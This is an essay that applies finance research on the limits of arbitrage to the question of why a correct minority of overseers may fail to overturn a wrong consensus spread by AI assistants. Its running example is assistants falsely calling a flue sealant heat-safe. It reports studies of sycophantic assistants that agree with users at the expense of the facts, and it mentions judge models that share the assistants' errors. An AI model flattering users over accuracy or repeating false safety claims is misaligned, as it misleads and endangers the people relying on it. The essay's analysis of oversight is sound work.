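# Why a correct minority of overseers may fail to correct a mistaken AI-driven consensus

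## Arbitrage, and what would correct a mistaken AI consensus

Arbitrage means trading against a wrong price to profit when it corrects. It matters to economists because it gives traders a reason to fix errors. A trader who spots an underpriced share can buy it, and the buying pushes the price up. But costs and risks often stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. These are called limits to arbitrage, and Barberis and Thaler (2003), in *A survey of behavioral finance*, treat them as one of the two building blocks of behavioural finance, along with the psychology of the people who make the mistakes.

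A similar problem can arise with AI systems. An AI-driven consensus is a belief that nearly everyone holds largely because a few popular assistants give the same answer to the many people who ask. Sometimes the consensus will be wrong, and sometimes a few overseers will know that it is wrong. An overseer is any person, organisation or model whose task is to check AI output, such as an evaluator, an auditor, an expert user or a second model acting as judge. Economists have spent decades studying whether a correct minority can correct an error in a market. Their answers are discouraging, and they are worth applying to AI with some care.

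### A trade that ought to be safe

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with about the simplest arbitrage a real trader could attempt. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Suppose exchanges in London and Frankfurt both trade a contract for the same German government bonds, with a face value of 250,000 Deutschmarks (DM), for delivery on the same day. The contract costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt, so at least one of those prices must be wrong. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt makes DM5,000 whatever happens to bond prices, because on delivery day she can hand over in Frankfurt the bonds she receives in London.

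She doesn't get it straight away, though. The exchanges require deposits (DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt), and they pay out gains and charge for losses as prices move. If both contracts soon settle at DM242,500, each exchange pays her DM2,500 and returns her deposit, so she makes DM5,000 on an outlay of DM6,500.

But suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same. The Frankfurt exchange now charges her DM5,000, so she has lost money even though she was right. The gap has widened to DM10,000, and someone starting the trade now would make twice as much. If she can find the cash and keep the position open, she gains DM10,000 when the gap eventually closes, which covers the loss and leaves the DM5,000 she originally expected. If she can't, she has to close the position and take the loss.

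Even this example doesn't fit the textbook definition of arbitrage, a trade that needs no capital and carries no risk. The example is also simplified. The actual London and Frankfurt contracts had somewhat different trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so the two halves of the trade did not cancel exactly. Shleifer and Vishny call such trades risk arbitrage and think that most real arbitrage in bonds and shares is like this. It is therefore more useful to define arbitrage broadly enough to include risky trades.

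### Why wrong prices should not last

A price is wrong when it differs from the asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given the income it will actually yield. *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* defines this as the present value of all the asset's payments. For example, a bond that pays 5 a year forever has a fundamental value of 100 when the interest rate is 5%.

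Noise traders, people who trade on mistaken beliefs, can push prices away from that value. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of investors who mistake stockbrokers' tips or patterns in price charts for real information. Informed traders can buy when the price is too low, but when it is too high, those who don't already own the asset have to sell it short, which means borrowing it and selling it to profit if its price falls. Someone who borrows a share, sells it at 100 and buys it back at 80 keeps 20, less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to 130 instead, she loses 30, and her possible loss has no limit. Borrowing the asset also costs money. As *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) explains, the short seller hands over cash as security and may earn less than the market rate of interest on it.

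The classical argument that informed traders will correct wrong prices comes from Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama. Friedman made his version in a 1953 essay on exchange rates, which Tavlas (2024) describes in *The Antagonists* as a reply to the economist Ragnar Nurkse. Nurkse had concluded, mainly from the history of the French franc between 1922 and 1926, that floating currencies cause destabilising speculation. Friedman answered that speculators can destabilise a price only if, on average, they buy when it is high and sell when it is low, which loses them money. As De Long and colleagues spell out, the argument implies that arbitrageurs gain this money and the losing speculators eventually disappear from the market.

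Friedman offered this argument without empirical evidence, as Tavlas points out, and it doesn't always hold in theory. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist constructs a case in which shocks to money supply growth persist and speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. When the shocks pass quickly, Ljungqvist finds that Friedman is right.

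Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, considered a situation much closer to an AI-driven consensus, in which people's mistakes feed on each other. Fama allowed that some investors are opinion leaders. One who overvalues a share attracts investors who already agree and persuades others who had no good reason to change their view. If nothing interferes, these errors accumulate into a bubble. But sophisticated traders who see the price rise above the share's value expect it to fall back, so they sell or sell short. With enough such traders, the bubble may never start.

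Fama already assumed that traders were copying the same mistake, so pointing this out does not answer him. The dispute is over whether the people who know better have the means and motive to act. His conditions are that there are many sophisticated traders, that they have sufficient resources, and that they expect the price to return to value eventually.

Shleifer and Vishny agree that a vast number of tiny arbitrageurs, each risking almost nothing, would keep prices close to fundamental value. But most of the millions of small traders lack the necessary knowledge. The few specialists who have it trade with money from wealthy individuals, banks and endowments, which understand the trades poorly and may withdraw their money after a loss.

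Arbitrageurs can't safely rely on prices returning in the end either, because they may not be able to wait that long. De Long and colleagues show this with a simple model in which two assets pay the same fixed dividend forever, so both are worth exactly 1. Anyone can convert the first asset into goods at that rate, which fixes its price. The second exists in a fixed quantity, and its buyers must later sell it to the next generation of traders, whose mood nobody can predict. This uncertainty is enough to make its price fluctuate, even though everyone knows what the dividends will be. Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of this second asset, and they can earn higher returns than the informed traders who avoid it. When they do, losses don't drive them out of the market as Friedman argued.

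This result is somewhat disputed. Gromb and Vayanos report later work in which the two prices converge once interest rates can adjust or borrowing is limited. They still accept the broader point that the risk of others becoming more wrong deters people from betting against them.

An older doubt is whether traders who spot a pricing error have a motive to correct it. The Tokyo Foundation's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) contrasts Friedman with John Maynard Keynes, who thought that professionals make their money by guessing what other traders will believe next. On Keynes's reasoning, it is not sensible to pay 25 for something you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to price it at 20 in three months, so a trader can recognize an error and still not correct it.

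Gromb and Vayanos fit a good part of this into one line. Say that outside investors insist on buying *u* shares of an asset whatever it costs, and that arbitrageurs have to supply those shares by selling short. In their model the price comes out at

price = expected payoff + ασ²(1 − ρ²)*u* + *c*

where α measures how much the arbitrageurs dislike risk, σ² is the variance of the asset's payoff, ρ is its correlation with a second asset that they can use as a hedge, and *c* is the cost of shorting one share. Everything after the expected payoff is error. With a perfect hedge (ρ = 1) and free short selling the error is zero however large *u* gets, which is the world of Friedman and Fama. With an imperfect hedge the error grows with *u*: the more demand the mistaken investors bring, the further off the price. Money doesn't appear in the formula at all. When Gromb and Vayanos add lenders who insist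 on security, arbitrageurs with a perfect hedge can be sure of closing the gap only if their wealth is at least 2*u*ε, where ε is the furthest that a payoff can stray from its average. The 2 is there because they must put up security on both halves of the trade.

### From prices to answers

Suppose builders use a certain sealant around boiler flues, and every popular AI assistant wrongly says it is safe at high temperature. A testing group of five people has heated samples in an oven and measured the seal failing, but contractors keep using the sealant.

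The testers are in roughly the same position as the arbitrageur. Their equivalent of capital is backing, meaning the money, access, attention and credibility that others lend an overseer and can withdraw. Their equivalent of a delivery date is, at best, a settlement event, meaning an outcome that shows everyone which answer was right.

| In a market | With AI answers | In the sealant case | How good is the match? |
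|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The answer most people act on | "Safe at high temperature" | Loose: each user gets a separate copy |
| Fundamental value | The true answer | The seal fails when hot | Good, if a test can decide |
| Noise trader | A user or system that repeats the popular answer unchecked | A contractor who asks an assistant and looks no further | Fair, but repeating an error may cost nothing |
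| Arbitrageur | An overseer in the correct minority | The five testers | Loose: no profit is waiting for them |
| Short selling | Disputing the answer in public | Publishing the measurements | Poor: there is nothing to borrow or sell |
| Capital | Backing | A grant, laboratory time, a reporter who returns calls | Fair, though backing is hard to count |
| Payoff date | A settlement event | An investigation that traces a fire to the sealant | Loose: it has no date and may never come |

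Above all, an answer has no single price and no owner.

A share has one price at any moment, which protects buyers who know nothing about it. *The End of Behavioral Finance* sets out the usual defence of traditional economics, that it doesn't matter if many people make bad decisions so long as the "marginal investor", whose decision determines the price, is rational. An ignorant buyer then pays a fair price. The contractor has no such protection. He gets whatever answer the assistant gives him, even if five people across town know better. To help him, they have to reach him, someone he listens to, or the companies that run the assistants.

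An AI company that accepts the testers' measurements may be able to change its assistant's answer for every user at once. This has no real parallel in the stock market, where persuading one trader does not reset the share price. The comparison may therefore make correction look harder than it is when a few companies control the answer and are willing to listen.

On the other hand, correction is harder because nobody owns the claim that the sealant is safe. The testers can't borrow the claim, sell it at a high price and buy it back for less once it is discredited, so being right doesn't in itself earn them anything. The contractor loses no money by being wrong until there is a fire. Friedman's mechanism, in which mistaken people lose money until they drop out, therefore has very little effect. Someone who repeats a false answer and never hears of the consequences can keep repeating it indefinitely.

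The other big difference is time, since the bond trader knew the delivery date. Shleifer and Vishny observe that professional arbitrage is concentrated in bond and currency markets, where specialists can tell with some confidence when a price is wrong and can collect quickly, and that there is much less of it in shares, where values are harder to work out and the truth comes out slowly. If the comparison with AI holds, people should be quick to correct errors that soon become obvious, such as computer code that won't run. The sealant is a mixed case, because the testers can settle the question for themselves in an afternoon with an oven, but everyone else may have to wait years for an answer.

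### Five ways for correction to fail

With the sealant in mind, it's possible to say where the process can break down.

1. Correcting the error does not pay. The group bears the cost of the tests and of the argument that follows, while the benefit goes to everyone who lives near a boiler.
2. The group loses its backing too early. Its funders see five people contradicting every popular assistant, and no fires, and they cut the grant a year before the first one. This is the bond trader's problem again, and Shleifer and Vishny built their main model around it.
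3. Informed parties wait for each other. An insurer and a university laboratory may have the same suspicion as the testers. Each would speak up in company, and none wants to go first.
4. Institutions penalise overseers for disagreeing, or the overseers share the error. A certifier who fails a product that everyone else passes may lose the client. A judge model that learned from the same web pages as the assistants may hold the same false belief, in which case it has nothing to report.
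5. No settlement event comes. The seals fail slowly, inside walls, and investigators put the damage down to bad workmanship.

Any one of these failures may be enough to prevent correction. A rich and patient funder would solve the funding problem but wouldn't fix a judge model that shares the assistants' mistake. A fire that proved the point conclusively would still come too late for a group that had broken up the year before. The failures also make each other worse, because a longer wait for a settlement event gives funders more chances to lose patience.

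All of this assumes that the testers are right. Finance models can build in that assumption, as Shleifer and Vishny do when they stipulate that arbitrageurs know the asset's fundamental value and the investors behind them don't. Nobody can stipulate who is right in a real dispute, and it is hard for outsiders to find out. If the testers are wrong, perhaps because the oven was badly calibrated, then the funders who leave and the insurer who stays quiet are behaving sensibly, and the consensus survives because it is true. The five failures would look much the same from outside in either case, so a consensus outlasting its critics is no evidence that the critics were right.

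## Errors that no one can profit from correcting

An error is exploitable if someone who spots it can gain by acting against it. Friedman's and Fama's arguments depend on wrong prices being exploitable. But a price can be badly wrong, and many people can know it, without anyone being able to profit.

Suppose, for example, that 100 similar houses come up for sale in a town where 150 buyers are convinced that prices only ever rise, and each will pay up to $400,000. A thousand other people have looked at the local employment figures and think the houses are worth $250,000. The houses will still sell for about $400,000, because 150 optimists are more than enough to buy all 100. A sceptic who owns a house can sell it, and one who doesn't can refuse to buy. Sceptics can do nothing more to lower the price, because nobody will lend them a house to sell now and buy back later. If the houses were selling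 for $150,000, any of the sceptics could profit by buying one, and their bids would push the price up. A market like this should therefore contain many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones.

### When only the optimists can trade

The economist Edward Miller made a similar argument about shares in 1977. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) summarises it: if pessimists can't sell short, the price reflects only the views of optimists. Suppose five investors value a share at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, each wants at most one, and only one is for sale. The two who value it most bid against each other and the price ends up above 120, although the average opinion is 100. If the two pessimists could each borrow a share and sell it, three shares would be for sale, and the price would have to fall to 100 or below to find three buyers.

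Miller's argument works only if some buyers are naive. Lamont and Thaler point to a 1987 model by Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia in which the uninformed traders are rational. They know that short selling is difficult, realise that some bad news is missing from the price, and bid less to allow for it, so shares don't become overpriced. In principle, a contractor who has heard no objections to the sealant could likewise realise that anyone with an objection had little reason to voice it, and trust the assistant a bit less, though probably few contractors think like this.

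The best-known case of a price that was plainly wrong and hard to trade against is that of Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. Palm belonged to 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and said it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Each 3Com share was therefore a claim on about 1.525 Palm shares plus part of everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 per 3Com share in cash and securities.

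Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day. At that price 1.525 Palm shares cost $145, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145 too. It closed at $81.81, having fallen from $104.13 the day before. The implied value of the rest of 3Com, in dollars per share, was

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −63.16

or about −$22 billion for the whole company. This makes no sense, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid and a share is never worth less than zero. It was no secret either. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both discussed it the next day, and the implied value was still negative on the 47th day of trading.

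The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short. It avoided most of the dangers that the bond trader faced in London and Frankfurt, or that De Long and colleagues described, because the two prices had to come into line when 3Com handed over the shares. But a trader had to borrow Palm shares first, and at the start there were hardly any to borrow. Only 5% of the company was in public hands, and many of the brokers and institutions holding those shares had agreed not to lend them straight away. Short sellers had borrowed and sold 19% of the publicly traded shares by the first monthly count, 45% by the second and 148% at the peak in July. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The gap between the two prices narrowed as the supply of borrowed shares grew.

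Lamont and Thaler estimate the cost of the shortage from the prices of options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share later at a set price. A trader can combine options to get the same payoff as a short sale. Two weeks after the flotation, a trader who bet against Palm this way until November was in effect selling the share at $39.12, while it was trading at $55.25. If 3Com's Palm shares are valued at the options price, the rest of 3Com is worth a small positive amount, $1.56 a share. So most of the apparent free money disappears once the difficulty of short selling is counted. When nobody can sell short, traders may have no profit left to make even though prices are wrong, which Lamont and Thaler call "market efficiency with very wrong prices".

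Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, dispute that the prices were wrong. The owner of a publicly traded Palm share could lend it to short sellers, for fees that reached 60% a year, whereas 3Com couldn't lend the Palm shares it held, so the traded shares were worth more. In their illustration, a Palm share that trades at $100 and will earn $28 in lending fees before the handover is worth only $72 inside 3Com. The handover was also uncertain. They cite a study of 84 cases in which a parent company appeared to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30% of them, the prices never came into line, for instance because the parent cancelled the plan or another company took it over.

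This explains a good deal, but a 28% discount isn't enough to account for the first day's prices. It would still make the Palm shares inside each 3Com share worth $104, when the whole 3Com share cost $82. Fees and doubts about the handover would together have to take 44% off the price of Palm to bring the implied value of the rest of 3Com up to zero. Lamont and Thaler also point out that however often people lend a share, somebody ends up owning it and earning no fee, and at the peak these owners held $2.5 billion of Palm. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt reply that these owners may have doubted that 3Com would go through with the handover. Both sides agree that an outsider who noticed the discrepancy on 3 March had no cheap way to profit from it.

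### Betting against an AI answer

The sealant testers need some equivalent of a short position, something they can take on now and profit from when people stop believing the answer.

Testers could short the shares of a company whose assistant gives the wrong answer, if its shares trade publicly. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the sealant error eventually costs it $50 million, which is a generous estimate, it loses 0.005% of its value. Testers who short $100,000 of its shares can then expect to make $5 from being right, before paying to borrow them, while an ordinary 1% daily move in the share price will gain or lose them $1,000. The company that makes the sealant is a better target, since a ban might halve its value, but it may be privately owned or sell hundreds of other products. Many false answers, such as a wrong filing deadline or a botched description of first aid, have no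 such company behind them.

A prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen, at least allows a bet on the sealant itself. The testers might bet that the building regulator will withdraw its approval of the sealant by the end of next year. They could be right about the sealant and still lose, because the bet depends on what the regulator does and when. They also need people to bet against, and few people would bet money on a question about flue sealant.

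Building a rival assistant to get one answer right would be absurd, and if contractors did start switching to it, the established companies could correct their own answer within days. A rival sealant is more promising, because its maker would gain a sale from every contractor who switched and might happily pay for the oven. This is probably the testers' best hope of finding someone with a financial motive, although contractors have good reason to be wary of measurements that a competitor paid for.

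A lawsuit could pay a lot, but generally only to someone who has been harmed, and no one has been harmed before the first fire. After a fire, a homeowner would have to prove that the seal caused it. If she sued the AI company, she would probably also have to show that her contractor relied on the company's assistant. The testers might earn a fee as expert witnesses.

The direction of the error matters, as it did with houses. If the assistants wrongly said that a safe sealant was dangerous, its maker would lose sales and would pay for tests, publicity and lawyers to correct the mistake. When they wrongly say that a dangerous sealant is safe, its maker benefits. If this is right, errors in a product's favour should last longer than errors against it, at least where no competitor is paying attention.

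### Who pays for the oven

Correcting the sealant answer is a public good: nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose it costs $20,000 to run the tests and publicise them, and 50,000 households would each gain $10 worth of safety. The total benefit is $500,000, so the work is well worth doing. But no household will spend $20,000 to gain $10, and if someone else does the work, each household gets its $10 whether or not it contributes.

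In principle the testers could charge for what they know. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, by Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), is the classic account of the trouble with this in markets. In their model, a trader can pay to research what a risky asset is likely to return, or just look at the price for free. Researchers buy when their findings are good, which raises the price, so other traders learn something without paying. A perfectly informative price can't last, because nobody would pay for research if those who did fared no better than those who didn't. But if nobody does any research, the price contains no information, and it becomes worth paying for some.

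What rescues the market is noise. In the model the supply of the asset varies at random, so an uninformed trader who sees a high price can't tell whether the researchers have found good news or the asset happens to be scarce. Traders take up research until it no longer leaves them better off than the rest. If some traders do research and others don't, then at that point

(uncertainty given only the price) ÷ (uncertainty given the research) = e^(2*ac*)

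where uncertainty is the variance of the asset's payoff and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, for example, people who rely on the price face about 11% more variance than people who do the research, and this difference is just enough to pay the researchers back. If research gets cheaper, the price becomes more informative.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because more noise makes research more profitable, so more traders do it and the price ends up as informative as before. With the sealant, if twice as many contractors believe the wrong answer, the harm doubles but the testers earn no more. The testers also have no noise to conceal their findings. Once they publish their measurements, every reader knows what they know, which puts them close to the case in which nobody pays for research.

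Selling the result privately is also difficult, because a prospective buyer can copy it. Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, study an arbitrageur who has found two mispriced assets and needs more money to trade them. A bank has the money and, unlike the investors in Shleifer and Vishny's account, the expertise to check the idea. To get the money, the arbitrageur must explain the trade, and the bank can then make the trade itself. The law doesn't protect trading ideas, so only the bank's reputation restrains it, since later arbitrageurs will avoid a bank that steals ideas.

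This restraint fails for the best ideas. In the model, the maximum profit from a trade grows with the square of the imbalance that noise traders have created, so a mispricing twice as large is worth four times as much. The bank stands to lose its future business with other arbitrageurs, and the value of that business depends on how good their ideas are on average, not on the value of the current idea. Banks can therefore be trusted with ordinary ideas, but arbitrageurs keep the most valuable ones to themselves and trade them with too little money, so the largest errors get too little correction. Competition between banks makes this worse because it reduces the profit that a bank would lose by damaging its reputation.

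Kondo and Papanikolaou trace the difficulty to a paradox described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer can't judge what information is worth until she has it, and then she has no need to pay. Suppose the testers tell an AI company that one of its answers about boilers is dangerous and offer to say which for $20,000. The company can't tell whether the offer is worth taking. But if the testers mention the sealant, the company can buy a tube and an oven and check for itself by the evening. Being easy to check makes the error easy to settle, but it also lets the company use the finding without paying the testers.

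If the company takes the finding, homeowners benefit because the answer gets corrected. But the five testers become less likely to test the next product. A company can partly prevent this by promising a bounty in advance, if people believe it will pay.

### Whether competition rewards the right answer

This argument may underestimate competition between AI companies. If every popular assistant is wrong about the sealant, a company whose assistant is right can offer something the others don't. It is enough that some company wants customers and that customers prefer correct answers, even if nobody can short anything and the testers make no profit.

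Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, makes a formal case that competition breaks up uniformity. The paper models people who use AI tools to produce something and earn less when others produce the same thing. Suppose two producers each choose between items worth 3 and 2, and split the value if they pick the same one. If both always choose the first, they get 1.5 each. In equilibrium, each picks the first item four times out of five, and they average 1.8 each. Adding more producers spreads the choices further.

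The same pressure affects which tool people choose. Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a given category that begins with a given letter. Players who gave the same answer shared the point. A player on her own did best with Meta's Llama 3.1, which gave a valid answer 92% of the time, against 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. With more players, the order reversed. Llama's first answer was usually valid, but when it varied its answers, many of the new ones were wrong. Phi could give a wide range of valid answers, so its users gave the same answer less often. A tool that scores lower on accuracy can therefore win more users than one that scores higher, and Raghavan proves that this can also happen in the general model.

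Raghavan restricts the model to markets that penalise similarity, such as art and advertising. A contractor loses nothing when other contractors use the same sealant, and the question of whether it survives heat has only one right answer. The model always has an equilibrium in which everyone uses a tool that ranks every answer correctly, but it assumes that producers receive the true value of whatever they make. A player who gives an invalid answer doesn't score. Competition can favour an assistant that is right about the sealant only if customers notice its accuracy. The contractor gets paid for the job either way and may never hear about the fire.

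Recent experiments suggest that people often don't, or that they care more about other things. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, each given different instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts, and a baseline got no special instructions. They first tested the versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong or alternative answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the version told to agree 8.7%.

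About 400 people then used the assistants, half to discuss policy questions such as a four-day week and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. This is only indirect evidence against the idea that customers reward accuracy. The policy questions had no agreed answer, and nobody in the email task found out later that the assistant had misled them, so people were mostly rating its manner. The email writers also produced about equally good emails whichever version they used, which gave them little reason to prefer the accurate one.

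Other studies have also found that people prefer AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a flattering, agreeable model 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

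The evidence is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to a more agreeable version, perhaps because companies have already made their models about as agreeable as customers want. Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation, since their users didn't rate the flattering versions above the baseline either. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, choosing it 5.6 percentage points more often. That may well be because its answers were better, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show this.

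How much this matters for the sealant depends on who is asking. A contractor who has used the product for ten years and wants reassurance will dislike the correct answer, and may think less of an assistant that sticks to it. An apprentice with no opinion won't mind hearing that the seal fails, but he can't tell that this answer is better than the usual one. Competition should work best where customers soon find out that an answer was wrong, or where a large customer such as an insurer can afford to test the assistants before choosing one.

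The testers can give their measurements away. Correcting the answer would cost an AI company very little, and some companies would do it because it is right. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect many such reports, many of them mistaken, and it has to pay someone to work out which to believe, even though very few customers will join or leave over flue sealant. If nobody replies, the testers will have to repeat the work, publish it and keep pressing for a correction. Since the correction earns them nothing, they will need outside funding.

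## Losing support before being proved right

Outside funding would pay for the testers' oven, but a foundation can withdraw its grant. If a new assistant also recommends the sealant, the testers will look more isolated, even though their measurements are just as good.

### When a wrong price gets worse

De Long and colleagues call the market version of this danger noise trader risk, the risk that mistaken traders will stay mistaken for a long time and may become even more mistaken in the meantime. It differs from fundamental risk, the risk that an asset turns out to be worth less than its buyer expected. The bond trader ran into noise trader risk when the Frankfurt price rose to DM250,000.

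Their model, in which an asset pays a fixed dividend forever and is worth exactly 1, shows how much this risk can matter. Averaged over time, the asset's price is

average price = 1 + μρ*/*r* − 2γμ²σ²/(*r*(1 + *r*)²)

where μ is the proportion of traders who are noise traders, ρ* is how far they overestimate the next price on average, σ² is the variance of their misjudgements, *r* is the interest rate and γ measures how much traders dislike risk. Suppose the noise traders are right on average, so ρ* is zero and the middle term disappears. If they make up 40% of traders, σ is 0.1, the interest rate is 5% and γ is 1, the last term comes to about 0.06. The asset then sells for 0.94 on average, although every informed trader knows that it is worth 1.

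The discount depends on traders having to sell before the noise traders' mood passes. Informed traders who could wait long enough would buy at a low price, fairly confident of selling at a high one. De Long and colleagues suggest that real traders might not be able to wait because the people who employ money managers evaluate them frequently.

### Trading with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny build their main model around this pressure. It has three dates and three kinds of participant: noise traders, arbitrageurs, and investors who give the arbitrageurs money to trade with. The arbitrageurs know from the start that an asset is worth *V*, but the investors don't. At date 3 everyone learns this value and the price becomes *V* regardless of earlier trading, so an arbitrageur who buys below *V* and holds until then is certain to profit.

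The noise traders in the model are too pessimistic. At date 1 they undervalue the asset by *S*₁. At date 2 they either recover or become more pessimistic and undervalue it by *S*₂. The arbitrageurs start with *F*₁ and spend *D*₁ of it on the asset at date 1. If the price is still too low at date 2, they spend everything they have left, *F*₂. There is one unit of the asset for sale, so its price is the total that people spend on it:

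*p*₁ = *V* − *S*₁ + *D*₁

*p*₂ = *V* − *S*₂ + *F*₂

The arbitrageurs' money at date 2 depends on how they have done so far:

*F*₂ = *F*₁ − *aD*₁(1 − *p*₂/*p*₁)

The part in brackets is the fraction the arbitrageurs have lost on the asset, and *a* measures how strongly investors react. If *a* is 1, the arbitrageurs' funds fall by exactly what the trade lost. If *a* is 1.2, investors withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. Investors react only to the results of the trade because they don't see the reasons for it.

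Suppose *V* is 1, *S*₁ is 0.3, and the arbitrageurs have 0.2 and spend all of it. The price at date 1 is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Then the noise traders become more pessimistic and *S*₂ is 0.4. The new price and the money the arbitrageurs have left depend on each other, so they have to be worked out together. With *a* at 1.2, the arbitrageurs end up with 0.1636 and the price falls to 0.7636.

The arbitrageurs now have a much better opportunity than at date 1. Buying at 0.9 returned 11% if they held until date 3, and buying at 0.7636 would return 31%, also with certainty. But they held 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 units at date 1 and can now afford only 0.1636/0.7636 = 0.214, so they have to sell some of the asset when they should be buying more.

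How far the price falls depends on the investors:

| What investors do after the loss | *a* | Arbitrageurs' money at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Units held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all of it | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| Leave in what remains | 1 | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
| Withdraw 20 cents more per dollar lost | 1.2 | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| Withdraw a dollar more per dollar lost | 2 | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |
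| Withdraw two dollars more per dollar lost | 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |

In the last row, the price is the same as it would be without arbitrageurs. The withdrawals have such a large effect because each forced sale lowers the price, which increases the loss that investors are reacting to. When *a* is 1.2, an extra 0.01 of pessimism lowers the price by nearly 0.014.

The arbitrageurs can anticipate this. In the example, they invest everything at date 1 only if the chance of growing pessimism is below about 35%. If the chance is 50%, they invest 0.174 and keep the rest in cash, and the price at date 1 is 0.874 instead of 0.9. So the price is further from the true value even before anyone has lost money. Traders who knew that investors would replace their losses would have no reason to hold back.

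Shleifer and Vishny think something like this happened with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. The shares fell sharply, and funds that specialise in cheap shares bought a lot of them, but the shares kept falling. Many of these funds lost most of the money they managed and had to sell, which pushed prices down further. Bank shares did very well afterwards, but many of the funds did not last long enough to benefit. A more famous example is Tiger Management, a hedge fund that closed in 2000 after avoiding technology shares.

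### Why sensible funders leave

In the model, investors who withdraw their money after a loss are fully rational. They can't tell whether the loss came from chance, a market error getting worse, or a bad trader.

Suppose an investor believes that 70 out of 100 traders are skilled. In a given year, 30% of the skilled traders and 60% of the unskilled ones lose money, which is 21 skilled traders and 18 unskilled ones. If her trader loses money, the chance that he is skilled falls from 70% to 54%. He may well be one of the 21, but she has no way to find out, so she would be sensible to move her money to someone with a better record.

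If all traders were equally skilled and investors knew it, investors would learn nothing about a trader's ability from a loss. The loss could only mean bad luck or a better bargain, so they would have reason to put more money in. Investors therefore react most strongly to losses when traders vary a lot in ability, and less strongly when market sentiment swings so much that even good traders often lose.

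The trader could try to prove her skill by promising to cover her investors' losses. Shleifer and Vishny doubt this would work. She may not have enough money to honour the promise, and she may not be sure of her own ability. An unskilled trader with little to lose could make the same offer and hope to get lucky.

### How general the problem is

Shleifer and Vishny discuss several things that would weaken their result. Investors may be slow enough to withdraw their money that the price recovers first. Some hedge funds prevent withdrawals for one to three years, although this is uncommon because it can leave investors stuck with a bad manager. Traders with several different positions are unlikely to lose on all of them at once. Other traders have money that doesn't depend on their recent results, and if enough of them buy as the price falls, it recovers and nobody has to sell. Shleifer and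 Vishny doubt that enough such money would arrive after a severe shock. By then most specialists have committed their funds, and outsiders lack the experience and reputation to replace them.

Shleifer and Vishny's claim is about extreme cases, in which prices are far from the truth and the arbitrageurs have already spent their money. They reach no general conclusion about whether sensitive investors make markets less accurate on average. In their model, the price at date 2 either recovers completely or gets worse. If it could recover part of the way, the arbitrageurs would make a small profit, and investors would give them more money, which they would use to push the price closer to *V*. Sensitive investors would then speed up the correction.

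In *Asset Mispricing, Arbitrage, and Volatility*, Emmons and Schmid (2002) change the model so that the trader earns fees like a real hedge fund manager's and keeps them invested in the fund. They find that arbitrageurs reduce both mispricing and volatility, however sensitive their investors are. The original example is mostly consistent with this. When *a* is 1.2, the price falls to 0.76, whereas without arbitrageurs it would have fallen to 0.6.

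Correcting a mistake is harder when the mistaken side can defend its position. In *Outsized Arbitrage*, Makarov (2020) studies a trader whose position is so large that he can support its price by buying more. A challenger who can ignore temporary losses will still bet against him, because she profits in the end, but one whose investors won't tolerate such losses may never start. Makarov's main example is the "London Whale", a trader at JPMorgan Chase who built up a position of more than $150 billion in credit derivatives, which are contracts linked to the risk that borrowers won't repay. Several traders bet against him but failed to correct the prices. Then frustrated insiders told the press about him, and the bank had to unwind the position, eventually losing $6.2 billion. The sealant's maker could similarly defend its product by paying for more advertising whenever the testers publish something.

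### Judging evaluators by agreement

The testers don't automatically lose money when another assistant repeats the error, whereas the bond trader's exchange charged her for every unfavourable move. Of the model's two losses, they face only the withdrawal of support, not the trading loss. Their position is therefore safer than an arbitrageur's, as long as the foundation doesn't treat growing agreement with the assistants as a sign that the testers have failed.

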